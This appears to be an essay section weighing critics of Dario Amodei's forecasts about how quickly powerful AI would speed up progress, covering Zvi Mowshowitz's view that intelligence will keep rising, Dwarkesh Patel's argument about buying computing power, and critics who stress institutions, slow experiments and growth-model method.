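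### Critics on both sides

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Amodei overstates the limits by treating intelligence as nearly fixed. He expects a nation of geniuses in a datacenter to immediately work on better AI, solve robotics and use its computers more efficiently, so he thinks asking what it would do over several years in a steady state is "mostly asking a wrong question". He accepts that other inputs matter, but denies that intelligence would stay at one level long enough for them to determine the rate of progress.

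Mowshowitz is wrong to suggest that Amodei assumes AI mostly stops improving. Amodei expects AI to get smarter but thinks the extra intelligence will matter less. He has not shown that it will matter less, though, and his own guess about robotics supports Mowshowitz. If robots followed powerful AI by a year or two, AI could start to expand the supply of equipment early in the decade Amodei is forecasting. Mowshowitz doesn't estimate how long that expansion would take, which would depend on factories, mines and permits. He puts the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 below 10%, so he expects it later than Amodei does, but he also expects it to change more.

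In a related objection, Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run an actual country of human geniuses in a datacenter, because the geniuses could start their own companies if existing ones refused to use them. Amodei replied that computing power has to be ordered a year or two ahead, and that a company whose revenue arrived a year late would go bankrupt. He also asked whether $1 trillion of computing a year would bring substantially more gains than $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Such competition gives a company a reason to buy more, but it doesn't show that the extra computing would speed up progress for everyone.

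Critics on the other side disagree with Amodei mostly about the size of the limits, which they think he understates. Cowen and Teslo give more weight to institutions, and McCarty to slow experiments, so all three could use Amodei's list and still forecast slower progress. Critics who work on growth models object more to the method. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls two influential reports on growth of 30% a year useful as thought experiments but limited in method. Amodei's lower range stays below the most extreme of those forecasts, but he has published no calculation behind it.
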